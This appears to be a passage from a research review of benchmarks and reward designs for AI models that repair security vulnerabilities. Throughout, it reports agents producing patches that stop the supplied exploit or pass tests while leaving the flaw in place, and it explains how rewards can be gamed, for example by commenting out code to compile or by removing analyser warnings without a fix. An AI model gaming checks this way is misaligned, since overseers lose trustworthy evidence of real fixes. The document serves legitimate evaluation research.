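A correct patch need not match the text of the developers' patch, because a vulnerability can have more than one acceptable repair. Yu and colleagues give an example from CPython, the standard implementation of Python. After an error, a cleanup routine tried to release items that the program had never initialised. The developers recorded how many items were ready, so that the cleanup would stop there. A repair tool instead set every item in advance to an empty value that the cleanup could safely handle. Both patches remove the flaw, though the tool's does slightly more work.

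A patch's location also doesn't determine whether the fix is real. When a generated patch had already failed the developers' new tests, Yu and colleagues classified it as missing the root cause if it changed a different function from the official patch. This is a reasonable way to sort failures but would make a poor reward, because a patch that added checks to both of the parser's callers would get no reward if the official patch had changed `copy_body`.

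A stronger argument for requiring the same behaviour is that when a legitimate input has exactly one correct result, all real fixes must produce it. Any correct repair of `range(9.9, '0')`, for example, has to return the same ten numbers. For an attack, though, the definition only requires that the program keep to the security rule, so the parser could drop an oversized message, send back an error or close the connection. Tests can be stricter. The developers of the image-metadata library Exiv2 specified the full text of the error output in one test, so a safe patch with different wording would fail.

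The claim that a match between two patches is sufficient needs two premises. The first is that the patches behave identically. Similar text does not guarantee this, because one wrong variable can make a check useless. No finite set of tests can prove it for every input either.

The second premise, that the developers' patch is a real fix, does not always hold. An exact copy of the 2016 plexus-utils patch would reproduce its security hole, and a copy of the first OpenEMR prescription patch would lock out physicians. To avoid this problem, Shen and colleagues inspected every reference patch by hand when they built their benchmark, discarded tasks whose official fix left the root cause in place, and removed unrelated changes from the remaining patches.

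Matching the reference patch is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a fix to be real. A match is still useful evidence if someone has independently checked the reference patch, particularly when the comparison concerns behaviour on legitimate inputs. A mismatch justifies investigating a patch but not rejecting it.

### Who decides the scope

The two conditions leave some decisions to people, including which inputs belong to the same vulnerability. Liu, He and colleagues define success relative to the published report, so they call the official InLong patch effective even though `forceDelete` remained open. The patch is incomplete under the broader rule that nobody may delete another group's data. The later CVE number doesn't settle whether `forceDelete` is a separate vulnerability, because two CVE entries can share a root cause.

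The broader rule is better for security, but it can be unfair to a model that was asked to repair one operation. A designer could handle this by stating the scope in the task. *P2Patch* counts a new attack as the same vulnerability if it exploits the same weakness and crosses the same security boundary, even through a different entry point. When Liu, He and colleagues analysed why patches failed, they listed the affected operations before looking at any of the patches. This order matters because an evaluator who sees a patch first might unintentionally define the scope as whatever the patch covers.

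People also have to decide what behaviour is intended. For `range()`, PHP's documentation describes it. For access control, Liu, He and colleagues note that developers rarely write the policy down, so the source code is often the only record of it. That record is unreliable because vulnerable code handles at least some requests wrongly. A model can compare how similar operations check permissions, but a maintainer may have to say whether a difference is a mistake or a deliberate exception.

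Tests record some of these decisions, and which ones they record depends on how designers select the tests. Designers commonly require functional tests to pass on the original, vulnerable program, as Luo and colleagues do when building training tasks and Liu, He and colleagues do in their benchmark. This ensures that the tests describe behaviour the program already had, but it also excludes every legitimate input that triggers the flaw. The PHP test could not meet this requirement because the original program crashed on the call. To cover such inputs, designers need a second set of tests that fail on the vulnerable program and specify what the repaired one should return.

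## How often patches pass the tests and leave the flaw

When developers fix a vulnerability, they often add tests that specify the repaired behaviour. Yu and colleagues used such tests to measure how many bad patches the usual checks accept. Their benchmark, PVBench (March 2026), covers 209 vulnerabilities in 20 C and C++ projects. Each case has a PoC, the project's existing test suite and the tests the developers added with their fix.

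In one CPython case, `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` crashed the interpreter, and the developers' test requires the call to raise a `TypeError`. A test for HDF5, a library for storing scientific data, checks the return value of each call in a sequence. It passes only if the call that used to crash now reports failure.

Three repair systems made five attempts per vulnerability with each of two models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 stopped the PoC and passed the existing tests. The developers' tests rejected 1,250 of those, or 42.3%. The rejection rate ranged from 32.3% to 49.8% across system-model combinations.

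Not all of the 1,250 patches left the program open to attack, so the 42.3% combines surviving flaws with broken behaviour. Yu and colleagues compared the patches with the official fixes and found that 680 violated the program's specification, like the PHP patch that raised an error on a valid call. They judged that 515 missed the root cause and that 55 failed because of poor coding practice. In one of the root-cause failures, a script crashed the Python interpreter by deleting an attribute that syntax-tree objects must have and then creating such an object. The repair tool added a null check to the general-purpose routine where the crash occurred, but the developers corrected the code that creates the object.

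### Fuzzing outward from the exploit

Developers' tests usually cover only a few inputs. For PatchBench (September 2026), Shen and colleagues generated many more inputs by fuzzing. The benchmark has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, and they ran 11 agents on it, including the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge.

For each task, they fuzz the vulnerable program twice, for ten minutes each time. One run starts from the PoC, follows its path through the program up to some branch and then diverges. The other explores the program more widely. They run the resulting inputs on both the vulnerable program and a copy with the reference patch, which gives two sets:

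- Crashing inputs cause the reported crash in the vulnerable program but not in the patched copy.
- Benign inputs cause no sanitizer error in either. Fuzzing produces them, so they may include malformed data that a real user would never send.

The run that started from the PoC found most of the new crashing inputs, with a median of 33 per vulnerability compared with 4 from the wider search. These inputs serve as held-out exploits, which are PoCs used to score a patch but never shown to the system that wrote it.

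An agent's patch must stop every crashing input from crashing the program. On the benign inputs, the patched program must trigger no sanitizer errors and produce the same final output as the program with the reference patch. Depending on the task, this output is a decoded value, a generated file or the result of an API call. The researchers run the reference version three times on each input and discard inputs whose output varies. The patched program must also pass every unit test that the reference version passes.

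In the parser example, fuzzing outward from the 200-byte PoC would probably produce messages with n = 201 and n = 300. These messages would expose the patch that rejects only n = 200 and the one that enlarges the buffer to 256 bytes. The fuzzer might still miss the unguarded binary path, because the PoC enters through the text path.

On average across the 11 agents, patches stopped the supplied proof of concept (PoC) in 83.1% of tasks but passed every check in only 45.3%. Checking the PoC alone therefore overstates the solve rate by a factor of 1.83. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the PoC in 97.2% of tasks and passed every check in 59.2%.

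Codex's percentages work out to 207 tasks in which its patch stopped the PoC, 174 in which the patch also blocked every other crashing input, and 126 in which it passed everything. So 33 of the 207 patches (16%) left the program crashing on a related input, and another 48 (23%) blocked every crashing input but failed a check on behaviour. At least 16% therefore left the flaw in place, and the true share may be higher because 20 minutes of fuzzing finds only some of the dangerous inputs. Some of the 48 may also have left the faulty logic untouched, as the mruby patch did.

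Checking only whether a patch stops the PoC can also rank agents wrongly. The open-source agent OpenHands stopped 96.2% of PoCs with GPT-5 and 77.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, yet it solved slightly fewer tasks with GPT-5 (42.3% versus 44.1%).

Shen and colleagues chose difficult cases, keeping only vulnerabilities whose official fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report. An agent therefore could not find the right place to patch just by following the report. The inflation is probably smaller on a more typical mix of vulnerabilities.

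### Java, Meta's benchmark and PatchEval

A different group of bad patches passes when functional tests are the only check. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) asked Gemini Flash for five patches for each of 64 Java vulnerabilities in the Vul4J benchmark. The paper gives the model's version as 2.0 in one place and 3.0 in another. The model received the code and the weakness class but had no tools or test results.

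Of 319 patches, 79 (24.8%) passed both the PoC and the functional tests, and 33 (10.3%) passed the functional tests but remained exploitable. One patch stopped the attack but broke a functional test, 164 failed both, and 42 did not compile. A reward based only on functional tests would accept the 33 functional but exploitable patches, which make up 29% of the 112 that passed those tests. Including the PoC in the reward would exclude them. This outcome was more common for permission flaws, where 7 of 20 patches were functional but still exploitable.

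Al-Maamari also gives each patch a partial score, which shows a danger of awarding partial credit:

score = C × (0.5 S + 0.5 F)

C is 1 if the patch compiles and 0 otherwise. S is 0 if the proof-of-concept exploit still works, and F is the number of functional tests the patch passes divided by the number the human patch passes. The median F was 0.999, so a typical patch that failed to stop the attack still scored about 0.5. If a designer used this formula as a reward, a model could get about half the maximum by returning the program unchanged.

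In 2025 Meta released AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities, and tested several models on 113 of the simpler ones. Its patch generator had the model rewrite one function from the crash report, then returned any build error or remaining crash for another try. With each model, about 60% of cases ended with a patch that built and stopped the crash. Only 5–11% of cases ended with a patch that also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison of the program's internal values with those of the official repair.

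The 5–11% doesn't describe current agents, because those models and that simple generator are too old. A breakdown for one model, Llama 4 Maverick, still shows what each check removed. The model produced 73 patches that stopped the crash, and 44 of them survived fuzzing. Only 12 of the 44 passed the comparison, and security experts who reviewed all 44 accepted 5. Fuzzing for crashes, without any check on behaviour, would therefore have let through 39 patches that the experts rejected.

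*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers Go, JavaScript and Python instead of C and Java. In these languages, authentication flaws and cross-site scripting are more common than memory errors. Of its 1,000 vulnerabilities, 230 could be run, and the best model or agent tested repaired 53 of these (23.0%). Different models repaired different vulnerabilities, with 98 repaired by at least one model and only 5 by all of them. The study counts a patch as a repair if it passes the security and functional tests, so 23.0% is a rate of plausible patches. The result does not show how many of them a stricter check would reject.

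### 1Password's six hard cases

1Password ran the study that produced the 26.0% rate of clean fixes cited earlier. The company sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how well AI systems patch code. It chose six recent vulnerabilities that needed changes in several files, functions or code paths. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, using nine prompts and three environments. Some prompts gave a false cause or recommended the wrong fix.

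Besides the clean fixes, 20.1% of patches removed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid inputs. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, introduced another, or did both. 1Password had expected a success rate above 67%.

Critics said the study's constraints may have limited the tools. 1Password replied that a developer could plausibly work with default tool settings, cost limits and occasionally wrong guidance, and that the next question was whether stronger verification would change the results. Wrong guidance explains only part of the low rate of clean fixes, which was still just 31% when all the guidance was correct and fell to 15% when it was wrong. The effect of the tool settings and cost limits is still unknown. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* adds that the study did not include newer models such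 as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The grading is a more serious weakness. *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (flyingpenguin, 2026), a hostile blog post, cites passages of the full paper in which the two tested models also graded the patches. Their grades matched the researchers' review 65.9% of the time. With agreement that low, the percentages are rough estimates at best. The post's accusation of disinformation is much less convincing, since the details it relies on come from 1Password's own paper.

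### Why patches stop at the symptom

Agents often edit the code named in the crash report. Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, an older benchmark of 300 C and C++ tasks that checks only the supplied PoC. The agent passed 97.3% of the tasks. In 81% of cases, the patch changed a function on the crash stack, the chain of function calls active when the program failed. The developers' fix lay outside that chain for 92 tasks, but 64% of the agent's patches for these tasks changed a function on it and passed the PoC.

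A guard near the crash is sometimes a real fix, so that 64% is not a failure rate. PatchBench provides more direct evidence. Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later check, 41 added a guard near the reported crash and left other routes to the flaw open. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but the same malformed values could still reach other arrays.

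The task setup makes this kind of patch likely. PatchBench's prompt instructs the agent to fix the root cause, but the two commands it provides only compile the program and run the PoC. Once the PoC no longer crashes the program, neither command can show that anything is still wrong. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's solve rate only slightly, from 59.2% to 61.5%.

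Meta built the same bias into its generator by instructing the model to assume that the cause was in a function from the crash report. When the model retried within the same conversation, Meta also noticed more patches that merely avoided the crash. Yu and colleagues found high rejection rates for patches for null-pointer errors and stack overflows. They suggest that models may be adding the standard null or bounds check without looking for the underlying fault.

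A patch can also fit the supplied exploit too closely. Among the patches that 1Password classed as removing the vulnerability, more than a third blocked the way to a dangerous operation instead of making the operation safe. In Spring AI, a Java framework, user input could reach an unsafe expression evaluator. Both models often neutralised selected characters in the input instead of replacing the evaluator with a restricted one, which is the proper fix. Their patches may stop the supplied exploit but leave the evaluator open to an attack written differently.

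Agents can write incomplete patches even when they aren't given the exploit. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) describes a small benchmark of 20 Python vulnerabilities in which agents receive a written report or a code location but no runnable exploit. In a case from JupyterHub, a server for shared notebooks, GPT-5.4 mini found the right file and tightened one of the exemptions from the protection against forged requests. The patch passed all the regression tests, but the attack relied on a different exemption, which the model had left in place.

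### Patches that models may remember

Benchmark scores can also mislead because a model may have seen the developers' fix during training. A remembered patch can be a good fix, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new vulnerability.

Shen and colleagues measured how closely agents' patches resemble the official ones with a score they call DiffBLEU:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 B + 0.3 B_w + 0.2 M_syntax + 0.2 M_data

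B measures how many short sequences of code tokens the two patches share, and B_w does the same but gives more weight to programming keywords. The other two terms compare the syntax and data flow of the surrounding code. The method treats added and removed lines as different, and ignores comments and literal values such as the wording of an error message. The researchers count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. They checked this threshold on 100 patches that three people had labelled as similar or not similar to the official fix. It produced no false positives, and only 1.1% of the patches below it were similar.

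On SEC-bench, 22.0% of patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored above the threshold, as did 27.7% from Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and 24.3% from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The average was about 25%, compared with 11% when the same models received only the vulnerable code and could not use tools. The researchers suggest that agents gather more context, which helps the model recall the patch.

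The human labels confirm that DiffBLEU detects similarity, but they don't show what caused it. Two competent programmers might independently add the same missing length check, and an agent that can run the program may work out the developers' solution more often. The 25% is therefore the share of patches that memorization might explain.

PatchBench reduces the chance of recall by moving each old vulnerability into a newer version of the project and rewriting the code around it. With these changes, only 0–1.4% of patches from the three agents scored above the similarity threshold. This fits the memory explanation but does not prove it, because the tasks were also chosen to make the faulty code harder to locate. About 40% of the patches changed completely different places from the reference patch, which lowers the similarity whether or not the model remembers anything.

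### New flaws introduced by the patch

Removing one vulnerability can create another, and most checks are poor at detecting the new one. In PatchBench, 4.3% of tasks on average failed the check for new sanitizer errors on benign inputs, and the rate for Codex was 1.9%. That check catches only errors that a sanitizer can detect and that the generated inputs trigger.

One of 1Password's cases, a flaw in the Linux kernel known as Copy Fail, shows how graders can miss a new bug. According to flyingpenguin, which again draws on the full paper, the maintainers' first fix contained an off-by-one error that they corrected one commit later. The graders used the uncorrected fix as their standard. Of 783 generated patches, 248 contained the same error, but the graders flagged only 24. The researchers found the rest by comparing the code with the corrected fix.

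The study reported a 4.5% rate of newly introduced vulnerabilities. Adding the 224 missed patches would raise it to about 8%, if each counts as a new vulnerability. This corrects for only one of the six cases, so even 8% may be too low.

Al-Maamari cites an analysis of more than 20,000 issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from GitHub issues. In that analysis, language models fixing ordinary bugs introduced vulnerabilities at about nine times the rate of human developers. The rate may differ for security patches, where the model is told from the start that an attacker could exploit the code.

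### Do stricter tests reject good patches?

The failure rates above are too high if stricter tests often reject valid alternative repairs. Yu and colleagues checked for the opposite problem, flawed patches that pass, by comparing all 1,702 patches that passed the developers' tests with the official fixes. They judged 1,266 (74.4%) equivalent. Another 208 worked but were less obviously correct, and 56 worked but used more time or memory. The remaining 172 (10.1%) bypassed a check instead of repairing the fault. Together with the 1,250 rejected patches, these make up 48.2% of the original 2,952, so nearly half were bad, assuming every rejection was justified.

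Yu and colleagues didn't test that assumption. They sorted the 1,250 rejected patches by type of mistake, with no category for valid alternatives. Some of those patches may be safe repairs that failed only because a test was too specific, as could happen with the Exiv2 test that requires exact error wording. The 42.3% reliably measures disagreement with the developers' tests. It may somewhat overstate how many patches are bad for that reason, although the 172 bad patches that passed have the opposite effect.

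In PatchBench, Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing each patched program with a manually checked reference repair. If they had compared it with the vulnerable program instead, a correct mruby patch could have failed for changing the faulty results that the old program produced on some inputs. They also compare only the final output, while Meta's comparison includes local variables and function arguments, which can differ between two programs that behave identically.

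To test their output comparison, the researchers reviewed all 18 Codex patches that failed only that check and judged every one to be bad. This is good evidence that the comparison rarely rejects valid repairs, though it covers only one agent and excludes patches that failed the unit tests. Manual review also found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the root cause in place. Counting these as failures would lower the agent's solve rate from 59.2% to about 55%.

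Meta's comparison rejected none of the five patches that its experts considered valid, but five patches are too few to show that it rarely rejects valid ones. A method that wrongly rejected a third of valid patches would still pass all five about 13% of the time.

A security test can accept the official fix and still reject other correct ones. This happened in the benchmark of 20 Python vulnerabilities, where Claude Sonnet had written the hidden security tests from the advisory, the original code and the official fix. Each test failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one, but five rejected valid alternative repairs. Correcting those five raised the models' solve rates by 3–7 percentage points and left their ranking unchanged.

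### Why the rates differ

Some studies report the share of all attempts that succeeded, and others the share of accepted patches that later failed. Only the latter is close to the rate at which a reward would accept bad patches. It can be calculated for four of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Patches had already passed | Further check | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVBench | PoC and existing tests | Developers' new tests | 42% |
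| PatchBench, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | PoC | Related crashes, program output and unit tests | 39% |
| AutoPatchBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Build and PoC | Fuzzing and internal values | 91% |
| Vul4J (Java) | Functional tests | PoC | 29% |

An average of these figures would be meaningless because each row uses a different reward and a different stricter standard. Even the similar figures of 42% and 39% describe patches that had passed different checks. The PVBench patches had already passed the existing tests, whereas the PatchBench patches had only stopped the PoC. The PatchBench figure also comes from a much newer model working on deliberately difficult tasks. The 91% reflects an old model, a restrictive generator and a comparison strict enough to flag differences in internal values.

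The 23.0% from PatchEval and the 26.0% from 1Password do not belong in the table. Both divide successes by all attempts, so visible failures lower them, even though a reward would easily reject those failures. The two also define success differently, PatchEval by passing tests and 1Password's study by a grader's verdict.

Rates vary just as sharply between vulnerabilities within PVBench, where each one received 30 attempts. For 65 of the 209 vulnerabilities, every patch that passed the PoC and the existing tests also passed the developers' tests, while for 59, every such patch failed them. Another 71 had a mixture, and the remaining 14 had no patch that passed the PoC and the existing tests.

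If a designer trained a similar model on those 59 vulnerabilities and rewarded it for passing the PoC and the existing tests, the developers' tests would probably reject nearly all the rewarded patches. GRPO would have few or no real fixes to reinforce. With the same reward on the other 65, the developers' tests would reject almost none of the rewarded patches. The choice of training tasks can therefore change how often a reward accepts bad patches, even if the checks stay the same.

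## Rewards that compare or judge the patch without running it

Most vulnerability datasets have no working build, PoC or tests. *SeCuRepair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its main argument for rewards that never run the patch. It adds that execution is resource-intensive and often fails, whereas a program can compare a patch with the published fix for any vulnerability that has one. Comparison-based rewards can therefore use much more data. *Vul-R2* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,789 C and C++ training examples from the PrimeVul dataset, while PVBench and PatchBench, which run every patch, have 209 and 213 vulnerabilities.

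A model can learn from such data without a reward, by imitating the developers' patches token by token. Yang and colleagues argue that imitation penalises valid patches that are written differently and teaches superficial patterns. When they renamed local variables in the code of ten vulnerabilities that earlier models had repaired correctly, the models failed on 40–70% of them. In one case, changing `plenbytes` to `nbytes` made a model called VulMaster replace a correct guard with an irrelevant function call. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own patches, which the reward must then score.

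### Similarity to a reference patch

The oldest of these scores is BLEU, which counts short runs of tokens that two texts share. Tokens here are the names, operators and brackets that make up the code. With runs of up to four tokens, the formula is:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the patch's n-token runs that also occur in the reference. BP penalises patches shorter than the reference and equals exp(1 − r/c) for such a patch, where c is the number of tokens in the patch and r the number in the reference. CodeBLEU combines BLEU and keyword-weighted BLEU with measures of syntax and data flow, as does DiffBLEU, the memorisation score described earlier.

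Masud and colleagues describe SecRepair, a 2024 system whose reward combines CodeBLEU with BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations of them. They warn that textual overlap doesn't mean that code is correct or secure.

SeCuRepair averages four scores:

R = (BLEU + S_tree + S_data + S_control) / 4

S_tree is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the patch. S_data is the same share for data-flow links, which record where one variable's value depends on another's. S_control compares the patch and the reference by their maps of which statements can run after which. Comparing these maps exactly would be too slow for training, so the system repeatedly labels each statement with a summary of its neighbours and compares the labels. A patch that does not parse gets 0.

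A high score shows that the patch parses and resembles the reference in wording and structure. A superficial fix that copies most of the reference but gets a small, decisive part wrong can still score high.

Yang and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate explanations and patches from GPT-5 mini, keeping only patches that resembled the reference. They then trained it with GRPO, using eight attempts per task. Their curriculum ordered tasks by difficulty, measured by the number of separate places the developers' patch changed. The first stage covered tasks with one or two places, the second added those with three to five, and the last added the rest. Starting with single-place fixes alone had made the model's repairs too local.

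On the BigVul dataset, the model's CodeBLEU score rose from 24.5% to 27.6% after imitation. Training with BLEU as the only reward brought it to 32.0%, the four-part reward to 35.1% and the curriculum to 36.1%. However, three of the four parts of the reward are also parts of CodeBLEU, so adding syntax trees and data flow to the reward should raise the score whether or not the patches become safer. GPT-5 mini scored 31.0%, but it wasn't trained to resemble these developers' patches, so its lower score doesn't show that it repairs fewer vulnerabilities.

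Some evidence suggests that SeCuRepair learned more than wording. When the researchers replaced a variable name with a random string, its CodeBLEU fell by 3.4%, compared with 14.8% for VulMaster. VulMaster's older base model may explain part of that difference.

The human evaluation also measured similarity. Four people with experience in security and C or C++ rated how closely 309 patches matched the references in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a 3 or above as a "workable draft". SeCuRepair produced one in 58% of cases, GPT-4o in 50% and VulMaster in 20%. But 124 of SeCuRepair's 179 workable drafts scored exactly 3, which meant a partial fix or one with superfluous logic. The other 55 scored 4 or 5, compared with 50 for GPT-4o. Nobody ran the patches, so even those with top scores might not stop an attack.

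### Counting the overlap

The plexus-utils flaw shows how badly similarity can rank two patches. The reference below is the 2025 check, which closed the hole. Patch A leaves out the path separator, and patch B puts a different check in the calling function:

```java
// reference: accept if
canonicalFilePath.startsWith(canonicalDirPath + File.separator)
    || canonicalFilePath.equals(canonicalDirPath)

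// patch A: accept if
canonicalFilePath.startsWith(canonicalDirPath)
    || canonicalFilePath.equals(canonicalDirPath)

// patch B, in the calling function: accept if
target.startsWith(root)
```

Patch A still lets an archive write into the neighbouring folder `target_EVIL`. In patch B, both variables are Java `Path` objects that hold paths in standard form. `startsWith` compares whole folder names for these objects, so `target_EVIL` does not match `target`. Patch B accepts the same files as the reference.

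| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that also occur in the reference | 13 of 13 | 4 of 6 |
| Share of the reference's tokens covered | 13 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Matching two-token runs | 11 of 12 | 2 of 5 |
| Matching three-token runs | 9 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Matching four-token runs | 7 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| BLEU | 0.63 | 0 |
| Closes the hole | No | Yes |

Patch B shares only a dot, two brackets and the word `startsWith` with the reference. Its BLEU score is 0 because it shares no run of four tokens with the reference, though some implementations would raise this to a small positive number. Comparing syntax trees would also favour patch A, because its tree matches the reference's except for one small missing branch.

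Patch B matches the faulty 2016 check, `filePath.startsWith(dirPath)`, except for the variable names. The old check was insecure because its variables were strings, but the line doesn't show their types. Comparing the changed lines therefore cannot distinguish the flaw from the repair.

SeCuRepair could not produce patch B. It gives the model one vulnerable function and has it return a repaired version of that function, so the model cannot fix the bug in a caller.

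### Credit for remembering a published patch

A similarity reward is highest when the patch exactly copies the reference. The references are public, so the model's earlier training data may include them. A model that has memorized a reference can get the maximum reward without analysing the code, while a different valid patch gets less. GRPO then makes the memorized patch more likely. This matters in practice because about a quarter of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the official ones.

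Yang and colleagues found a related effect in models trained by imitation. Researchers usually split the datasets for these models at random, so functions from one project can appear in both the training and the test data. When Yang and colleagues kept each project in only one of the two sets, exact matches with the developers' patches fell by 88–90% for VulMaster and another model, FAVOR, while CodeBLEU fell by only 21–30%. Most of the exact matches had apparently depended on training on other functions from the same project.

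The reward also reinforces mistakes in published patches, such as the faulty boundary in the 2016 plexus-utils check.

### A model's verdict

A language model acting as a critic could in principle accept patch B, because it can consider what the code does. Vul-R2 uses such a critic. Its answer reward depends on whether the critic accepts the patch:

- If the critic rejects the patch, R = −2.
- If the critic accepts it, R = 1 + Sim, where Sim is the patch's similarity to the reference, from 0 to 1.

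A separate format reward is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and answer in the required tags and −1 otherwise. Masud and colleagues describe Vul-R2 as replacing reference matching with a learned verifier, but the formula includes both.

A high answer reward shows that the critic accepted the patch and, if the reward is above 1, that the patch somewhat resembles the reference. A superficial fix can earn a high reward by looking right. If the critic is given only the parser's text path, a length check there looks like a complete repair, even though the binary path is still unprotected. Vul-R2 also uses the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as both the critic and the starting point for training. If that model misjudges a kind of flaw, it may both write the wrong fix and approve it.

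Yang and colleagues rejected model judges for this task, citing a 2024 study in which leading models performed poorly at distinguishing vulnerable functions from their patched versions. Newer judges may do better. The later section on auditing covers tests of judges on repaired programs.

The similarity term can also penalize unusual repairs that the critic accepts. Suppose the critic accepts every attempt in a group. Half are near-copies of the reference with a similarity of 0.9, and half are unusual repairs with a similarity of 0.1. Their answer rewards are 1.9 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. If all have the same format reward, the near-copies get an advantage of +1 and the unusual repairs get −1. Training would then make the unusual repairs less likely, even though the critic accepted them.

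Wen and colleagues train a model in two stages. In the first, the model sees four candidate patches and must choose the right one and write out the repaired code. One candidate is the developers' patch, and the other three come from the model's own attempts. The published algorithm checks the format of these attempts but not whether they are wrong, so a valid patch could be treated as an incorrect option. In the second stage, the model repairs the code without any options.

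With ten candidate patches per vulnerability, Vul-R2 repaired 108 of 435 PrimeVul test cases, by the paper's count. OpenAI's o3 repaired 32 with five candidates each. A patch counted as a repair only if it matched the developers' patch token for token, so a correct patch written differently would count as a failure. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well o3 repairs code.

The exact-match score also makes it difficult to assess the critic. Without the critic, Vul-R2 matched 101 of the PrimeVul patches instead of 108, and 143 instead of 144 on a second dataset, SVEN. Wen and colleagues call the critic's effect on performance substantial, which seems too strong for such small differences. But a critic is meant to recognise valid patches that differ from the reference, and exact matching doesn't count those patches. The whole reinforcement learning phase added only 11 matches on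 PrimeVul, from 97 to 108. Most of the improvement came earlier, when adding worked explanations and programming-contest problems to the imitation data raised the count from 59 to 97.

### Warnings from a static analyser

A static analyser can check a patch without a reference. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SYNTHFIX*, include one in their reward:

R = λ₁ R_tree + λ₂ R_control + λ₃ R_Semgrep

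The first two terms score the patch's syntax tree and control flow. The third uses Semgrep, which searches code for patterns described in rules, to check whether the vulnerability is gone. A small additional model selects either imitation or training with the reward for each batch of code, based on the code's complexity.

A high Semgrep score shows only that the code no longer matches the rules. Suppose a rule flags the parser's call to `memcpy` because nothing checks the length. A patch could replace the call with a loop that copies the same n bytes, which would remove the warning but not the overflow. If the rule accepted any comparison involving n, a check that n is below 4,096 would also remove the warning, even though the buffer holds 64 bytes. Analysers also raise false alarms, so a real fix may leave a warning in place.

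Removing the Semgrep term hurt the results more than removing either of the others. For the CodeLLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, exact matches fell from 42.0% to 33.0% on JavaScript and from 35.6% to 27.1% on C. The Semgrep term therefore affects what the model learns, but the evaluation used only exact matches, CodeBLEU and a related similarity score. It did not measure whether the number of warnings fell or whether attacks still worked on the patched code. The data also make security hard to assess. The JavaScript set consists of general bug fixes, the C set comes from programming competitions, and one of the paper's two case studies is a repair to a function that adds up positive numbers.

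The other case study shows what an analyser's rules would need to catch. A web server inserts a visitor's text into a page, so an attacker can insert a script. The model trained only by imitation removed the `<script>` tags, a superficial fix because browsers can run scripts from other kinds of tag. The model trained only with the reward converted the dangerous characters into harmless text, which is much closer to a real fix. A single example can't establish a trend, but it suggests the kind of benefit that comparing attack results could measure.

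Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained agents to repair code that did not compile. When they rewarded only successful compilation, the compile rate jumped early and then fell back, but the share of correct repairs did not improve. An agent can make code compile without repairing it by commenting out the faulty line or replacing a function with an empty one. An agent could similarly remove the code that triggers a Semgrep warning, though no study cited here shows that training on warnings produces this shortcut.

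### Similarity as an early signal or a filter

Masud and colleagues defend similarity as a supplement to execution rewards. Execution rewards are often 0 for every attempt at first, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Similarity still distinguishes attempts that touch the relevant code from irrelevant ones. They cite PPO-Coder, a code-generation system whose reward adds syntax-tree and data-flow similarity to the test results.

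A weighted sum of execution and similarity scores can rank a patch that fails the tests above one that passes. Suppose execution has a weight of 0.3 and similarity 0.7. Patch A fails the tests but earns 0.44 for its BLEU score, while patch B earns 0.30 for passing them. Masud and colleagues recommend against sums in which a proxy can offset failed execution. A safer rule gives credit for similarity only if the patch passes the tests.

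This rule removes the early signal, because early attempts seldom pass. Giving similarity a very small weight does not solve the problem either. If every attempt in a group fails the tests, the rewards differ only in similarity, and GRPO divides those differences by their standard deviation, so the advantages are the same whether the weight is 0.7 or 0.01. While all attempts fail, the model trains entirely on resemblance to the reference, so a designer who wants the early signal should also decide when to switch it off.

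Li and colleagues instead check first whether the patch compiles. If it doesn't, it earns 0. If it does, it earns 0.5, and a language model, Kimi-K2.5, then compares it with the reference patch. It earns another 0.5 if the two are functionally equivalent. The researchers first strip unrelated changes from the reference so that the agent doesn't lose reward for leaving them out. When they combined this reward with scores for individual steps and controls for failed runs, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 53.5% on a task other than vulnerability repair. They counted a patch as accurate if it compiled and was functionally equivalent to the reference, the same two conditions that the reward uses.

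The half reward has the same weakness as a small similarity weight. If only one attempt in a group of eight compiles, its advantage is about +2.6 whether its reward is 0.5 or 1. Training would therefore reinforce commenting out the faulty line as strongly as repairing it, until better attempts appeared in the group.

To save compute, the system can also filter by similarity, building and running only the patches that resemble the reference. This would discard patch B before any test could show that it works. Checking that the code parses is a safer filter, because code that does not parse cannot be a fix.

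Masud and colleagues suggest using the tasks that can be run to check how closely a score computed without execution ranks patches in the same order as the execution results. Neither SeCuRepair nor Vul-R2 reports such a comparison. PVBench would be large enough for a first comparison, and scoring its patches that pass the PoC but fail the developers' tests would show how often a superficial fix outscores a real one.

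## Rewards that run the patched program

If a task comes with a working build and a PoC, the verifier can run the PoC against the patched program and check whether it still works. Masud and colleagues recommend making execution the main reward for program repair whenever patches can be tested, and adding critics or other signals only to make the feedback less sparse or the training more stable. Each check can rule out a different kind of bad patch, but none can prove that a patch is a real fix.

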